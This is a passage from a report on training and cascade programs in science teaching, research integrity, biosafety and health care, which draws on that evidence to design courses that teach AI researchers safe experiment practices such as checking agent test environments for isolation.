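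Reading a code of ethics takes much less effort and seems to have no more effect. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Everyone read 11 short stories about ethical decisions in software and said what they would do. The experimenters told some participants to consider the ACM code and gave the others no such instruction. They detected no difference between the two groups' decisions.

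The experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect, and it tested a brief reading rather than a code that an employer enforces. It is still a reason for caution about certifying researchers for reading and signing a set of principles. The participants had the code in front of them when they decided, whereas a certified researcher may have read hers a year earlier.

### What science teachers said and what they did

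University teaching is easier to check than research conduct because observers can film a class. Many American programs have tried to move science teachers from lecturing to "learner-centered" classes, in which students make predictions, test ideas and explain their reasoning to each other. Ebert-May, Derting and colleagues (2011), in *What We Say is Not What We Do*, filmed biology teachers who had attended workshops of this kind. In a survey, 89% of respondents said they had made their courses more learner-centered, but the films showed 75% of the teachers still mainly lecturing.

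Nobody had filmed the teachers before the workshops, so some may have lectured a little less than they used to and honestly reported a change. They gave lack of time as the main obstacle, according to *Teaching workshops fail to spur learner-centered teaching* (2011). The researchers concluded that teachers needed more direct practice, ideally by watching recordings of their own classes with an expert.

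Several of the same researchers then tried again with FIRST IV, the successor to FIRST II, one of the two programs in the earlier study. FIRST IV recruited 201 postdoctoral researchers in biology, in two groups. *Breaking the Cycle* describes how it worked. The postdocs attended a four-day workshop, where small teams each began designing an entire introductory course. They then taught a course, or part of one, while experienced biologists mentored them. After a year they returned for a three-day workshop to discuss what had happened and revise their plans, and then they taught again.

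The researchers collected 489 videos of the postdocs' classes and of comparison classes. Two trained experts scored each video without knowing the teacher's identity or the filming date. Of the postdocs who taught a full course, 86% ran learner-centered classes, or 74% counting only their second year. The share was under a third in the two earlier programs, about the same as among 20 biology teachers who had taken part in none of the three.

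| | FIRST II | FIRST IV |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years | Two years |
| Participants' average teaching experience | About 12 years | About two years |
| Main focus | Tools to use in the classroom | Teaching, getting comments and teaching again |
| What participants designed | One unit of a course | A whole course |
| Observed learner-centered teaching | Under a third | 86% of those who taught a full course |

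The better program was also shorter, so extra time cannot explain the difference. Its designers credit the postdocs' inexperience, the repeated practice and the experience of building a whole course. They admit they cannot separate these causes without a controlled study. Inexperience is a plausible cause because people who have lectured for 12 years have more to unlearn and a set of finished lectures to fall back on.

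Other differences could also have helped the postdocs. They had chosen to spend two years on teaching, and had the support of the scientists they worked for. Most held research jobs in which nobody formally assessed their teaching, so they risked less by experimenting. All the teachers, trained or not, picked which classes to film, and former participants recruited the comparison teachers. The scores experts gave the two groups still differed after the researchers allowed for class size, but the study cannot show how the postdocs would have taught without the program.

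The postdocs' beliefs about teaching changed slowly. Among the 28 who taught the same course twice, support for teaching as the transfer of information fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (0.49 standard deviations). Before they first taught the course, they had rated that approach about as highly as the learner-centered one. Teaching the course seems to have changed their views in a way that the first workshop alone had not.

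The program's one clear failure was in exam writing. It taught the postdocs to test analysis and reasoning, but on average only 12% of the points in their quizzes and exams required either. The rest tested whether students could remember and understand facts. The postdocs had changed how they ran a class, but they kept the old kind of exam. Those with small classes did little better, so the extra time it takes to grade open-ended answers probably doesn't explain much of this. The designers suggest that more mentoring on exams might have helped.

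### Whether the change lasted

Many of the postdocs later became faculty at other universities, where they had new colleagues and no longer had program staff to please. Derting, Ebert-May and colleagues (2016) found in *Assessing faculty professional development in STEM higher education* that the former postdocs continued to teach learner-centered courses.

A longer study, *Early investment pays off* (Emery, Maher and Ebert-May, 2019), followed participants for six to nine years after the program and paired each with a colleague in the same department. The former participants remained more learner-centered than their colleagues, and the pairing makes it less likely that a university's customs or class sizes explain the difference. *Environmental influences and individual characteristics that affect learner-centered teaching practices* also found that they were more confident in their teaching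 methods, and that participation in the program predicted how experts scored their classes.

Pairing does not remove self-selection, since people who volunteer for two years of training probably cared more about teaching to begin with. Another program, STEMFI, offers a partial check because observers visited classes before and after a year of training. *Iterating toward change* reports that teaching became significantly more student-centered. Two programs with regular practice have now produced changes that observers could see, and in one the change lasted after participants moved to new jobs.

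That is good news for training AI researchers, who also change jobs often. But an AI researcher, unlike a teacher in her own classroom, may depend on a shared computing environment that she has no permission to change. She could bring excellent habits to a new laboratory and still be unable to check what an agent there can access.

In the teaching studies, people's reports about themselves were also more informative when the question was about a particular course. The untrained comparison teachers claimed about as much experience with active learning as the trained ones, so their answers to that question did not distinguish the groups. When the postdocs were asked how they had approached a particular course, their answers had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts' scores, though this leaves over 80% of the variation in scores unexplained. For AI researchers, "Did you check the isolation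 of your last three experiments, and how?" is likely to be a better question than "Do you take safety seriously?", but someone should also check the answers against the logs.

### Workshops for engineers at Google

Google's ethics workshops are the closest thing to a large training program for AI staff that anyone has described in detail. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 70 workshops held for about 1,000 people between 2019 and 2025. Participants came from product and research teams, some of which worked on computing infrastructure or business software, so the results do not describe AI researchers alone.

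Each workshop lasted one or two days and focused on the team's own project. The organizers first met someone from the team and wrote a story set in a future where people were using the team's technology. Participants played users, regulators or people trying to misuse it, then discussed what was at stake and who was responsible. They finished by writing commitments that could go into their project plans, such as investigating a particular risk or changing a design.

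Lange and colleagues wanted to know why some engineers took this seriously and others dismissed it. They think it depends on "epistemic trust", meaning whether participants find the workshop and the people running it credible. They divide this trust into five dimensions and list 24 ways to lose it. The table gives one example for each dimension.

| Dimension | How a workshop can fail | What the organizers recommend |
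|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The story has little to do with the team's project | Learn about the project beforehand and write the story around it |
| Inclusivity | Senior engineers talk and junior ones defer to them | Collect written answers before anyone speaks |
| Agency | Participants say that managers or lawyers should decide | Return to the decisions that the team controls |
| Authority | The facilitator gets a technical point wrong | Pair an ethics specialist with a technical one |
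| Alignment | The discussion never reaches the team's actual work | Write commitments into existing project plans |

A facilitator can lose authority very quickly. In one workshop, the lead facilitator made a mistake about how the team's system worked. Engineers exchanged glances, and several stopped taking part. A colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the error, then explained why the ethical point still held, and the engineers rejoined the discussion. Other workshops did not recover from such mistakes.

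Passing responsibility to someone else matters especially in dual-use research. Engineers at Google said things like "legal would need to weigh in", much as the scientists in the 2022 drug-discovery experiment had assumed that security was other people's job. Sometimes a lawyer should decide, but the lawyer will hear about the problem only if the engineer recognizes it and reports it.

Friendly teams could also have poor discussions, because nobody wanted to disagree. In another workshop, a senior manager presented the project's ethical issues as reasons for decisions he had already made, and posted his opinions in the shared chat during the time set aside for quiet thinking. The facilitators asked for written answers and invited junior engineers by name to speak, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging him. But in some other workshops, calling on quiet people produced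 only short, reluctant answers.

Four of the 24 failures arise because the remedies conflict. A facilitator who knows the technology well may accept the engineers' view of a problem too readily. One who presents ethics as good for the product may win their attention but lose the ability to call the product a bad idea. Lange and colleagues do not claim to have solved this, and note that the facilitators work for the same company as the participants.

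They derive nine principles from the failures. In addition to the remedies in the table, they advise facilitators to explain that the workshop is not an inspection, agree on its goals with the team, challenge people without attacking them, and say why they are asking adults to role-play. This advice is sensible, and much of it applies to any course for busy, skilled people.

Lange and colleagues did not formally evaluate whether the workshops changed how anyone worked, and they call their conclusions "practitioner hypotheses". They checked on only some teams afterwards, and not systematically. Teams that had put their commitments into their plans still referred to those commitments in later project discussions, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect. But the teams that changed their plans may have been more committed from the start. All the researchers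 worked or had worked for Google when they did the study, and had an interest in the program's success.

Attendance was also voluntary, so the study has no data on teams that stayed away. Even in teams that volunteered, engineers asked whether the facilitators had come to impose their own values or block the team's work. Such questions could arise when some members had no part in the decision to attend.

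### Designing a course for AI researchers

The length of a course seems to matter less than what happens between the sessions. Observers could see little effect from three years of FIRST II or from 85 hours of training in Brazil. A two-day workshop, like those the UN's disarmament office runs for students, could still begin a longer program. Participants would return to their laboratories, run an experiment with a mentor's help, and meet again a few months later to compare what went wrong before running another. FIRST IV had 13 team leaders for about 100 postdocs at a time, or roughly one for every eight. At that ratio, a first cohort of 40 AI researchers would need five mentors.

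Mentors cost more than videos, so the organizers will be tempted to drop them when money runs short. Without mentors, the course would be much like the Brazilian one.

Employers must also give people time to use what they learn. The biology teachers said they had too little, and Google's teams tended to postpone ethics discussions when a product launch was near. A laboratory that sends a researcher on the course a month before a major release is probably wasting her place. It would be reasonable to ask her manager to approve the dates and a specific experiment before she enrolls.

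Participants should practice on an experiment from their own work, not an invented one. A researcher who tests agents could write her misuse assessment during the first workshop. Back at work, she would check her test environment for open connections while the mentor watches, then repeat the check alone before the next run. Some researchers won't be able to show an outsider their work, so the employer may have to supply the mentor or build a harmless copy of the environment.

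The project should run from the first plan to the release. Postdocs who taught only part of a course had classes that were less learner-centered than those of postdocs who taught a whole one, perhaps because they had to fit into someone else's plans. The exams in FIRST IV are another reason to cover every stage. A researcher who has learned to seal an environment may go on publishing as she did before, so the mentor should also read a draft of her release plan.

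It is less clear whom to teach first. FIRST IV suggests choosing people early in their careers, before their habits have set. But a new doctoral student may have no say over how her laboratory runs experiments, and her supervisor could forbid the practices she learns. Admitting her with a senior colleague from the same project would help, provided the teachers keep the colleague from dominating the discussion.

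The teachers should include someone who has run the kind of experiment participants run. Engineers in Google's training noticed even a single mistake, and AI researchers would quickly notice if a teacher's examples were a year old. Technical skill is not enough, since someone who builds hacking agents every day may no longer see anything odd in releasing one. Adding a misuse specialist costs more, but each teacher can catch what the other misses. Both should use ordinary words, because participants at Google had trouble following when facilitators talked about "deontology".

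None of these studies directly compares compulsory with voluntary attendance. Engineers who had taken mandatory ethics training often arrived at Google's workshops expecting to be bored or judged, which suggests that a bad compulsory course can make the next one harder to teach. Volunteers are easier to teach, but a voluntary course misses the people who see no need for it, some of whom may be running the riskiest experiments.

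Volunteers are the better choice for a first cohort because the teachers will make mistakes, and willing participants are more likely to help correct them. A laboratory can still require everyone to follow the practice without requiring them to take the course. For example, it could refuse to start an agent until someone has filled in a short form stating what the agent can reach and how they checked. The authorship trials suggest that such a form should be worded carefully. It is easier to answer yes to "Is the environment isolated?" without testing any connections than to answer "Which connections did you test, and what happened?"

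## Training trainers and counting whom they reach

A course for 4,000 AI researchers would need 500 mentors, with one mentor for every eight participants. In a train-the-trainer scheme, organizers try to recruit those mentors from the people they have already taught. They also call this a cascade. Experts teach a first tier of trainers, who teach a second tier of colleagues, some of whom may become trainers.

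Controlled studies among AI researchers also seem to be lacking for cascades, in which people are trained to teach others. Programs in research integrity, biosafety and health care have tried several cascade designs, but few have counted how many people their trainers went on to teach.

### How organizers build a scheme

*The VIRT²UE Train the Trainer program* describes a 60-hour European program that prepares people to teach research integrity. Participants spend four hours on an online course and five on assignments, then meet for two days to learn five exercises that get researchers to reflect on real cases and dilemmas. They then try out each exercise at their own institutions, which takes about 25 hours in total. After two hours of preparation, they return for one more day to discuss what happened and practice again under supervision. To receive a certificate, they must also train ten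 other researchers.

The practice at home takes up the largest share of the time, and an early trial suggests that trainers need it. *D6.2 Report on findings of the pilot evaluation* (Hooghiemstra, 2019) describes a pilot of three exercises in Athens with 16 people, all project team members or other specialists in research integrity. The 14 who answered a survey gave the training an average of 8.1 out of 10, but three did not feel confident that they could use it as trainers. Several asked to rehearse the trainer's role. Since some specialists felt unready after the exercises, an AI researcher who has never taught will probably need to practice too.

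The University of Bradford in England taught its trainers by video link. The National Academies' *Examples of Other Networks or Train-the-Trainers Programs* describes small groups of university teachers who attended lectures on dual-use research, worked through ethical dilemmas in interactive scenarios and compared experiences in an online community. By 2011 the course was entering its third cycle, and Bradford had added a shorter version. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran a biological risk management course for people who already had some teaching experience, and expected them to hold at least two training sessions a year afterwards. Neither description gives the number of people the trainers taught.

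The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, put more effort into choosing and supporting their trainers. They selected 28 scientists on merit for an institute in Jordan on responsible science, biosafety and dual-use research. Most were university teachers from the Middle East and North Africa. The instructors used the active teaching methods they wanted participants to adopt. Afterwards, the organizers offered small grants for teaching projects and brought some participants back for a reunion.

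The organizers' own assessment, the National Academies' *Evaluation, Insights, and Realities*, describes several problems with the training. Participants had to learn a new subject and a new way of teaching at once, in days that one of them described as running from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. The organizers had expected them to read the materials beforehand but had not made this clear. The grants often led universities to keep supporting the teaching, though lack of money still limited the audience. The reunion revealed that participants had surveyed their own students in very different ways, so the organizers recommended giving future trainers model questionnaires before they start.

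Dual-use research also seemed remote to scientists who lacked basic equipment or a reliable internet connection. AI safety practice could seem just as remote to researchers who share one rented server if all their trainer's examples come from companies with huge computing clusters.

Pakistan's biosafety association and the Fogarty International Center, part of the US National Institutes of Health, chose trainers by repeated testing. *A Cross-Sectional Survey to Assess Biorisk Management System* (Muhammad, Sarwar and colleagues, 2021) describes three tiers. Sixty professionals took a basic course, with tests before and after and a skills demonstration. The best then took a five-day course in presenting and communicating, where each had to teach an assigned topic and pass an oral exam. The best of those attended a practical laboratory workshop, and its top performers became "master trainers".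 Participants at every tier were supposed to train at least seven people and report back to the association.

If all 60 did so, they would have taught 420 people, but Muhammad and colleagues do not give the actual total. They do report that the share of diagnostic laboratories in one province with a proper container for needles and other sharp waste rose from 11% in 2012 to 45% in 2016. Many organizations were working on biosafety there at the time, and the later survey covered only 11 diagnostic laboratories, so the cascade may have contributed little to the increase.

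The closest program in AI is the one behind the student workshops run by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). INESC-ID, a Portuguese computing institute, describes it as a three-year initiative supported by the European Union. The two organizations have also produced materials for teachers. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) explains how decisions about developing and releasing research affect the risk of misuse. UNODA's *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* (2025), a set of model slides, covers how to identify such risks in its first session.

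The materials give teachers no practice in teaching the subject, and the teachers have made no commitment to teach it. Neither organization appears to have published an evaluation of how many teachers use the materials or what their students learn.

| Program | Who becomes a trainer | What the trainer must do | Support after the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIRT2UE | People who register and complete both meetings | Train ten researchers to get the certificate | Shared online materials |
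| Bradford | Small groups of university teachers | No stated duty | Online community |
| WHO | People with some teaching experience | Hold two sessions a year | None described |
| National Academies in Jordan | Applicants chosen on merit | Send a member of each team to the reunion | Small grants, help with questions |
| Pakistan | Top scorers at each tier | Train seven people and report it | Help with training at their own institutions |
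| SIPRI and UNODA | Any teacher who picks up the handbook | No stated duty | Handbook and slides |

The wording of a duty to teach affects how trainers behave. The WHO's trainers could meet their duty with two sessions for three people each. Those in VIRT2UE could teach ten people in one afternoon and then have no reason to continue. Counting the people taught also encourages trainers to lecture to large groups, because a supervised exercise takes longer and reaches fewer people.

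Networks of teachers tend to have many members who do little. Magne, Ibbotson and colleagues' *Lessons for Biosecurity Education from the International Nuclear Security Education Network* reports an estimate that only about 25% of the network's members participated regularly and used its materials locally. The network had 204 member institutions in 2023. King's College London, one of the most active members, held its last course for university teachers under the network in 2017 and later closed a related master's program partly for lack of funding. Counting the members of a biosecurity scheme could therefore greatly overstate how many are teaching.

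### How many people VIRT2UE's trainers taught

Trainer yield is the average number of people taught by each trained trainer, including trainers who teach nobody. CORDIS's *Virtue based ethics and Integrity of Research*, an EU summary of the VIRT2UE project up to November 2021, reports 470 trainers and over 3,300 researchers taught, which gives a yield of about 7.

The project had reached 15% of its goal of 3,050 trainers. The training had begun in spring 2020, about 20 months earlier. At that pace, the organizers would need almost 11 years in total to reach that goal. The pandemic may have slowed them, since the program depended on group meetings.

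A yield of 7 is also below the ten people each trainer had to teach to earn a certificate. If every researcher had only one trainer, at most about 330 of the 470 trainers could have taught ten people, and at least 140 could not yet have qualified. More could have qualified if trainers taught in pairs and both counted the same class. Either way, many trainers probably taught little or had finished their own training too recently to have reached ten people.

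An average can also hide large differences between trainers. The total would be the same if 47 of them taught 70 people each and the rest taught nobody. If most trainers teach a little, the organizers could help them find more students. If a tenth do all the teaching, it would be cheaper to identify the likely ones in advance and train only them.

The count covers researchers taught with "core elements" of the approach, which could mean anything from one exercise to a full course. *VIRT2UE* (Evans, Schmolmueller and colleagues, 2023) gives the same totals and adds that 82% of trainers felt the program had helped them learn how to organize and teach a course. That is encouraging, but it is the trainers' opinion and does not show what the 3,300 researchers learned.

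Despite these doubts, VIRT2UE deserves credit for publishing both its target and its results. Most of the other programs don't give the figures needed to calculate a yield.

### When a cascade keeps going

A cascade continues without its founders only if each trainer produces, on average, at least one new trainer. The number of new trainers per trainer is the trainer yield multiplied by the share of students who become trainers. CORDIS does not give this share for VIRT2UE, but if it were 5%, each trainer would produce 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 new trainers.

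The first 470 trainers would produce about 165 more, who would produce about 58, who would produce about 20, and so on. Each generation is 35% the size of the one before. The sum of such a shrinking series is the starting number divided by one minus the ratio:

470 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 720 trainers

Together they would teach about 5,060 researchers before the cascade died out. The founders would have gained about 250 trainers without extra effort, which is useful, but the total number of trainers would still be far below 3,050.

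The total depends heavily on the two rates, as the table shows for a scheme that starts with 470 trainers.

| People taught per trainer | Share who become trainers | New trainers per trainer | Trainers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | 0.35 | About 720 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.70 | About 1,570 |
| 14 | 5% | 0.70 | About 1,570 |
| 17 | 5% | 0.85 | About 3,130 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.00 | No limit until willing people run out |

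Doubling either rate more than doubles the final number of trainers. A cascade with VIRT2UE's yield of 7 would need one in seven students (about 14%) to become a trainer to sustain itself. That is a lot to ask of busy researchers when the training takes 60 hours. Reaching that rate would be easier if trainers invited their best students to help with the next class. The National Academies do this at their American summer institutes for biology teachers, recruiting future instructors from among the participants.

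The calculation assumes that later trainers teach as many people as the first ones did. They may teach fewer, because founders usually recruit the keenest people first and the easiest colleagues to reach will already have taken the course. But one trainer could teach hundreds of students if a university adopts the material in a compulsory course. CORDIS reports that some institutions have built VIRT2UE's approach into their own courses, which may matter more for its future than the number of trainers.

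Most organizers should therefore expect their cascade to shrink, and budget for new trainers every year. One advantage of a shrinking cascade is that mistakes have fewer chances to build up. In the 5% example, the original 470 trainers would teach 65% of all the researchers the cascade ever reached, so most students would be only one step from the experts. In a cascade that sustained itself for many generations, nearly all students would be more than one step away.

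### How TRACS lost content between tiers

A British trial of training for people who care for stroke patients at home shows how much benefit can be lost in one step of a training cascade. In an earlier trial at a single hospital, a small, enthusiastic team taught caregivers practical skills, such as helping someone move safely from a bed to a chair. Caregivers felt less burdened, patients had better psychological outcomes, and costs fell.

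Forster, Dickerson and colleagues (2013), in *A structured training programme for caregivers of inpatients after stroke (TRACS)*, tested whether ordinary hospitals could get the same results through cascade training. They randomly assigned 18 stroke units to the program and 18 to usual care, and enrolled 928 patient-caregiver pairs.

The program made no detectable difference. After six months, patients in the trained units scored 27.4 on a scale of everyday activities, against 27.6 in the others, a difference of −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 2.5). The trial's designers had considered six points large enough to matter to patients, so a benefit of that size is very unlikely. Caregivers' burden scores were 45.5 in the trained units and 45.0 in the others, a difference of 0.5 points (−1.7 to 2.7).

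In *Implementing a training intervention to support caregivers after stroke*, a separate team, Clarke, Godfrey and colleagues (2013), drew on over 1,200 hours of observation in six of the units with the program and four of those without it. The first tier of training had two full-day workshops, a month apart, with people who had run the original program. Two or three staff from each unit were supposed to attend and then teach their colleagues. The paper's attendance figures add up to 56 people on the first day but only 28 on the second.

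Back in their units, the trainers taught colleagues in sessions that averaged 40 minutes, and some lasted only 10 or 15. If each workshop day had seven hours of teaching, the colleagues got about a twentieth of the training time that the trainers did. The trainers had been able to question the program's creators and think through how it would work in their units, but their colleagues had little chance to do either.

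The cascade also missed some of the staff the program needed. Physiotherapists, occupational therapists and the trial manager led most sessions, while nurses led them in only three of the 18 units. Nurses found it harder to attend because they could not easily leave their patients, whereas therapists could postpone appointments. Most junior nurses, healthcare assistants and junior doctors in the observed units knew little or nothing about the program. Senior nurses said their staff were already teaching caregivers the relevant skills, but observers often saw no sign of it.

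Each unit also had a training manual and a DVD of the workshops. The observers never saw anyone use either to teach colleagues, and nobody mentioned them in interviews. A handbook for AI teachers could also go unused if its publishers only distribute it.

The trial did not test whether the short sessions caused its result. Forster and colleagues suggest that the weeks after a stroke may be a bad time to train caregivers. Timing cannot fully explain the result, since the earlier trial succeeded with training before patients left the hospital. Its success may have depended on an unusually good team, and usual care may have improved since then. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare units where experts taught all the staff with units that relied on a cascade.

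### What second-tier students learn

Other cascades have done better, at least on tests of knowledge. *The impact of train-the-trainer programs on the continued professional development of nurses* (Nexø, Kingod and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 studies with 1,808 participants. All 13 outcomes the studies measured moved in the right direction, but ten were measures of knowledge, two of skills and only one of practice.

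The reviewers could not combine the effect sizes, so they counted how many results had improved, which gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. All six results for knowledge among second-tier nurses improved. If improvement and decline were equally likely, six results would all improve or all decline only about 3% of the time. But people often do better when they take a similar test again, so improvement was probably more likely than decline even if the training had no effect.

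The only measure of practice came from a Dutch trial on suicide prevention. Nurses responded to video clips of conversations with suicidal patients, and those in departments with a cascade scored 6.6 points higher than those in departments without one. This test is closer to real work than a quiz on the guidelines, but nobody observed the nurses with actual patients.

Only one of the 11 studies compared a cascade with direct teaching by experts, and direct teaching worked better. Staff in American long-term care homes took a 77-item test on the mental health of older people. Their average score rose from 52.6 to 56.4 with direct teaching, but only from 50.7 to 51.5 with a cascade. The cascade's gain was so small that it could easily be chance, but it still counted as an improvement under Nexø and colleagues' method.

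*Exploring the 'train the trainer' model for delivering Making Every Contact Count* (2026), a study of a British health program, is more optimistic. According to the paper, research in health education shows that cascaded training is at least as good as other kinds, and in one study it produced better results than expert teaching. But Nexø and colleagues, whom the paper cites in support, concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether cascades work better than other programs.

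The most encouraging recent result comes from Portuguese schools. *WhySchool project* (Moreira, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a cascade that taught school staff to recognize mental health problems and refer students for help. Mental health professionals trained 195 school heads, coordinators and senior teachers for 16 hours. These staff then trained 593 colleagues for eight hours, a yield of about three colleagues per trainer among study participants. The colleagues showed moderate to large improvements in knowledge, stigma and confidence, and rated their training about as highly as the trainers had rated theirs.

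WhySchool passed on half of the original teaching time, far more than TRACS did. The professionals also continued to support the trainers, gave them structured materials and let them adapt the course to their schools. The trainers had authority over their colleagues' schedules, or were close to people who did. Any of these could explain WhySchool's better result, but so could the way the researchers measured it. The study had no control group, tested people only one or two weeks after the course, and did not check whether teachers helped more students. TRACS looked for benefits to patients and caregivers six months later, which is a much harder test.

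Some new programs still measure only the first tier. *Training of the trainer for health professionals* (Başer, Küçük and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day course in Turkey that prepared 20 Tanzanian doctors to teach disaster response. The doctors averaged 17.7 out of 20 on a test at the end, but they had not taken it beforehand, so some of them may have already known the answers. Başer and colleagues say they did not measure whether the doctors could teach or had taught since, but planned to check after three and six months.

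The loss between tiers can cancel the gain in numbers. VIRT2UE's two meetings take three days. Suppose experts spend three days preparing 15 trainers, who each teach seven people, for a total of 105. In that time, the experts could themselves have taught three one-day classes of 15 researchers, for a total of 45.

Suppose that people taught by trainers are half as likely to change their practice as people taught by experts. Teaching 105 people through trainers then has the same effect as teaching about 52 directly, and the cascade has almost no advantage. In the American care homes, the gain in test scores under the cascade was about a fifth of the gain under direct teaching. At that rate, the 105 would be equivalent to about 23 people taught directly, and the experts should have taught everyone themselves. The class sizes are invented, and a test score is a poor measure of practice, but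 the calculation shows why a scheme should measure both how many people its trainers reach and how much those people learn.

### Building a cascade for AI researchers

A laboratory should choose trainers from every group that sets up or runs hazardous experiments. In the stroke units, therapists did most of the teaching and few nurses attended the sessions, although the program needed both groups. A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it trained safety researchers but left out the engineers who configure the test environments or the outside firm that runs them. The best candidates are probably people whom colleagues already ask for help with their experiments. They should pass a practical test showing that they can do the checks they will teach, such as finding an open internet connection.

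Trainers also need to rehearse. A mentor could watch each trainer teach a small group before she teaches alone, and sit in on one of her sessions a few months later. Organizers could make the trainer's certificate conditional on that second visit, so that it reflects how she teaches as well as how many people came.

The session for colleagues needs a minimum length, perhaps half a day, and an exercise that trainers may not skip. The exercise could be finding the open connection in a practice environment, which would suit a class as well as an exam. Even if a trainer explains isolation badly, learners who find the connection themselves will have practiced the check. Ready-made environments would also be harder to ignore than a manual, since trainers could not run the session without them. Trainers should be free to change the examples to suit their colleagues' work.

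Employers have to release people from other duties, both to teach and to attend. A small grant could pay for a university group's computing time, or for someone to monitor an experiment while its usual supervisor is in class. Without such help, the people with the most urgent work will tend to miss the training.

To calculate the yield, organizers need a list of everyone who took a session, with the session's date and length, the trainer's name and whether the learner completed the exercise. Listing learners by name prevents double counting when two trainers share a class. The list should also include trainers who have taught nobody, since leaving them out makes the yield look higher. Organizers could ask these trainers why. Some may lack students or time, and others may have changed jobs. The list should not include colleagues who only picked up a habit from someone trained, because that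 influence needs a separate measure.

At VIRT2UE's yield, and if 5% of students became trainers, a first cohort of 40 would grow to about 62 trainers and reach about 430 people. To reach 4,000, the organizers would need to recruit about 370 trainers, either at the start or over time. Assigning one mentor to every eight researchers would take 500 mentors, which is not many more, and each mentor could stay with a researcher through a whole experiment. For hazardous work in a small field, it may be better to pay for mentors than to run a cascade. A cascade makes more sense for a few basic precautions that thousands of people need to know.

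Training trainers also spreads mistakes. A trainer who learned in June 2026 to tell models that they had no internet access might still be teaching this in September, after Anthropic had advised against it. Her students would have no reason to doubt her, and some might be teaching the same thing. If the organizers kept an up-to-date list of everyone taught, they could send them all a correction on the same day.

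## Getting norms to pass from trained researchers to their peers

A list of the people taught through a training cascade would leave out a researcher who never took a session but began to check her test environments because a nearby colleague checks his. She may have copied him. She may also have realized that her group expects the check, perhaps because someone asks about it whenever a member presents results. Or a colleague may have objected the one time she tried to start an agent without checking.

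To be copied, a trained researcher only has to do the check where colleagues can see it. Asking colleagues about their own checks takes some nerve, and a junior researcher who objects to an experiment her supervisor wants to start may damage her career. Anyone who hopes training will spread to peers has to decide who could do these things and how many such people a group needs.

### Why one trained colleague may not be enough

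A researcher needs to hear about a new guide to sealing test environments only once to know it exists, but following it takes time, so she may wait to see what others do. In 2007 the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy called the spread of such behavior "complex contagion" and gave several reasons why people want more than one example. Several colleagues following a practice are better evidence that it works than one, who may just be an enthusiast. People who fear looking overcautious want others to follow the practice too. Some practices, such as keeping a shared log of near-misses, are also of little use until others join in.

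Suppose an organizer has 12 places on a course and can fill them from 12 separate research groups. Each group has six people, who all work with each other. The last three columns of the table show how many people end up following the practice, including the 12 who took the course.

| Trained in each group | Groups reached | If one example is enough | If people need two | If people need three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
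| 1 | 12 | 72 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Training one person per group works best for spreading news. But if people need to see two examples before they change, it changes only those who took the course. In that case, training two people per group works best, and training a third is wasted. An organizer who doesn't know how many examples people need could train two people in some groups and three in others, and compare the results.

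People also differ in how many colleagues they need to see follow a practice before they adopt it. In a group of six with two trained members, the other four might need to see two, three, four and five colleagues do so. The person who needs two examples adopts the practice first, which gives the next person her three, and soon the whole group follows. If that first person needed three examples instead, none of the four would adopt it, although the group would be almost identical. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978. It is a good reason not to judge a course by whether the practice spread in a single group.

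Centola tested the value of repeated examples in an experiment published in 2010. He gave 1,528 people anonymous "health buddies" in an online community and emailed them whenever a buddy joined a health forum. In some networks, a person's buddies were also linked to each other, so that person was likely to get several emails. In others, the links were random. Everyone had the same number of buddies, but about 54% joined the forum in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones. Joining a free forum takes little effort, so repeated examples may matter more for a practice that delays an experiment.

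Weaker evidence comes from an American program for families. According to *Diffusion of effects of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention*, teenagers who had not attended were less likely to get drunk or smoke three years later if three or more of their friends had attended than if none had. Neither friendships nor places in the program were assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

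Links between groups probably work the same way. One friend on another team is enough to pass on news, but a practice will spread more easily if several people from each team regularly work together.

### Pupils who influenced their schools

A seed is a person whom organizers train because they expect others to copy her. Schools are convenient places to test whether seeds work, since researchers can survey every pupil and follow a whole school for a year. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2020), in *Changing Climates of Conflict*, describe an experiment at 56 middle schools in New Jersey. They asked 24,191 pupils to name up to ten schoolmates they had recently chosen to spend time with. They picked 28 of the schools at random and invited an average of 26 pupils in each, about 6%, to take a public stand against conflict.

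The researchers drew these seeds at random from a larger group that was representative of the school. Some seeds were "social referents", who ranked in the top 10% of their school for nominations. The number of referents in each group of seeds varied by chance, so the researchers could test whether well-connected pupils had more influence.

The seeds wrote their own messages. Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016) describes signed posters that showed who was involved, and orange wristbands that seeds gave to pupils they saw helping someone or stepping in to stop a conflict. The training sessions were voluntary, and more than half of the seeds attended regularly.

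In *Correction* (2018), Paluck and colleagues lowered the estimated fall in disciplinary reports from the 30% in that headline to 25% and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant. The experiment included thousands of pupils, but the researchers assigned the program to whole schools and had disciplinary records for only 49 schools. With so few schools, chance could produce a difference of this size. Staff also knew whether their school had the program, which may have affected what they reported.

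Princeton University also reports that conflict fell most in schools where social referents made up the largest share of the seed group. That share was random, so differences between schools are a less likely explanation, but the comparison covers at most 28 schools. According to NSF, the US science funding agency, pupils in schools with the program also reported talking more with friends about how to avoid conflict.

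An earlier experiment supports the idea that well-connected people influence their peers. EGAP's *Norms and Harassment in a Social Network* describes how Paluck and Shepherd randomly chose some of a school's social referents, or well-connected pupils, to perform skits, read essays and lead discussions about harassment. Shepherd (2015) reports that exposure to these pupils changed what others thought was normal in the school and how they behaved. People apparently learn what a group expects by watching its most connected members.

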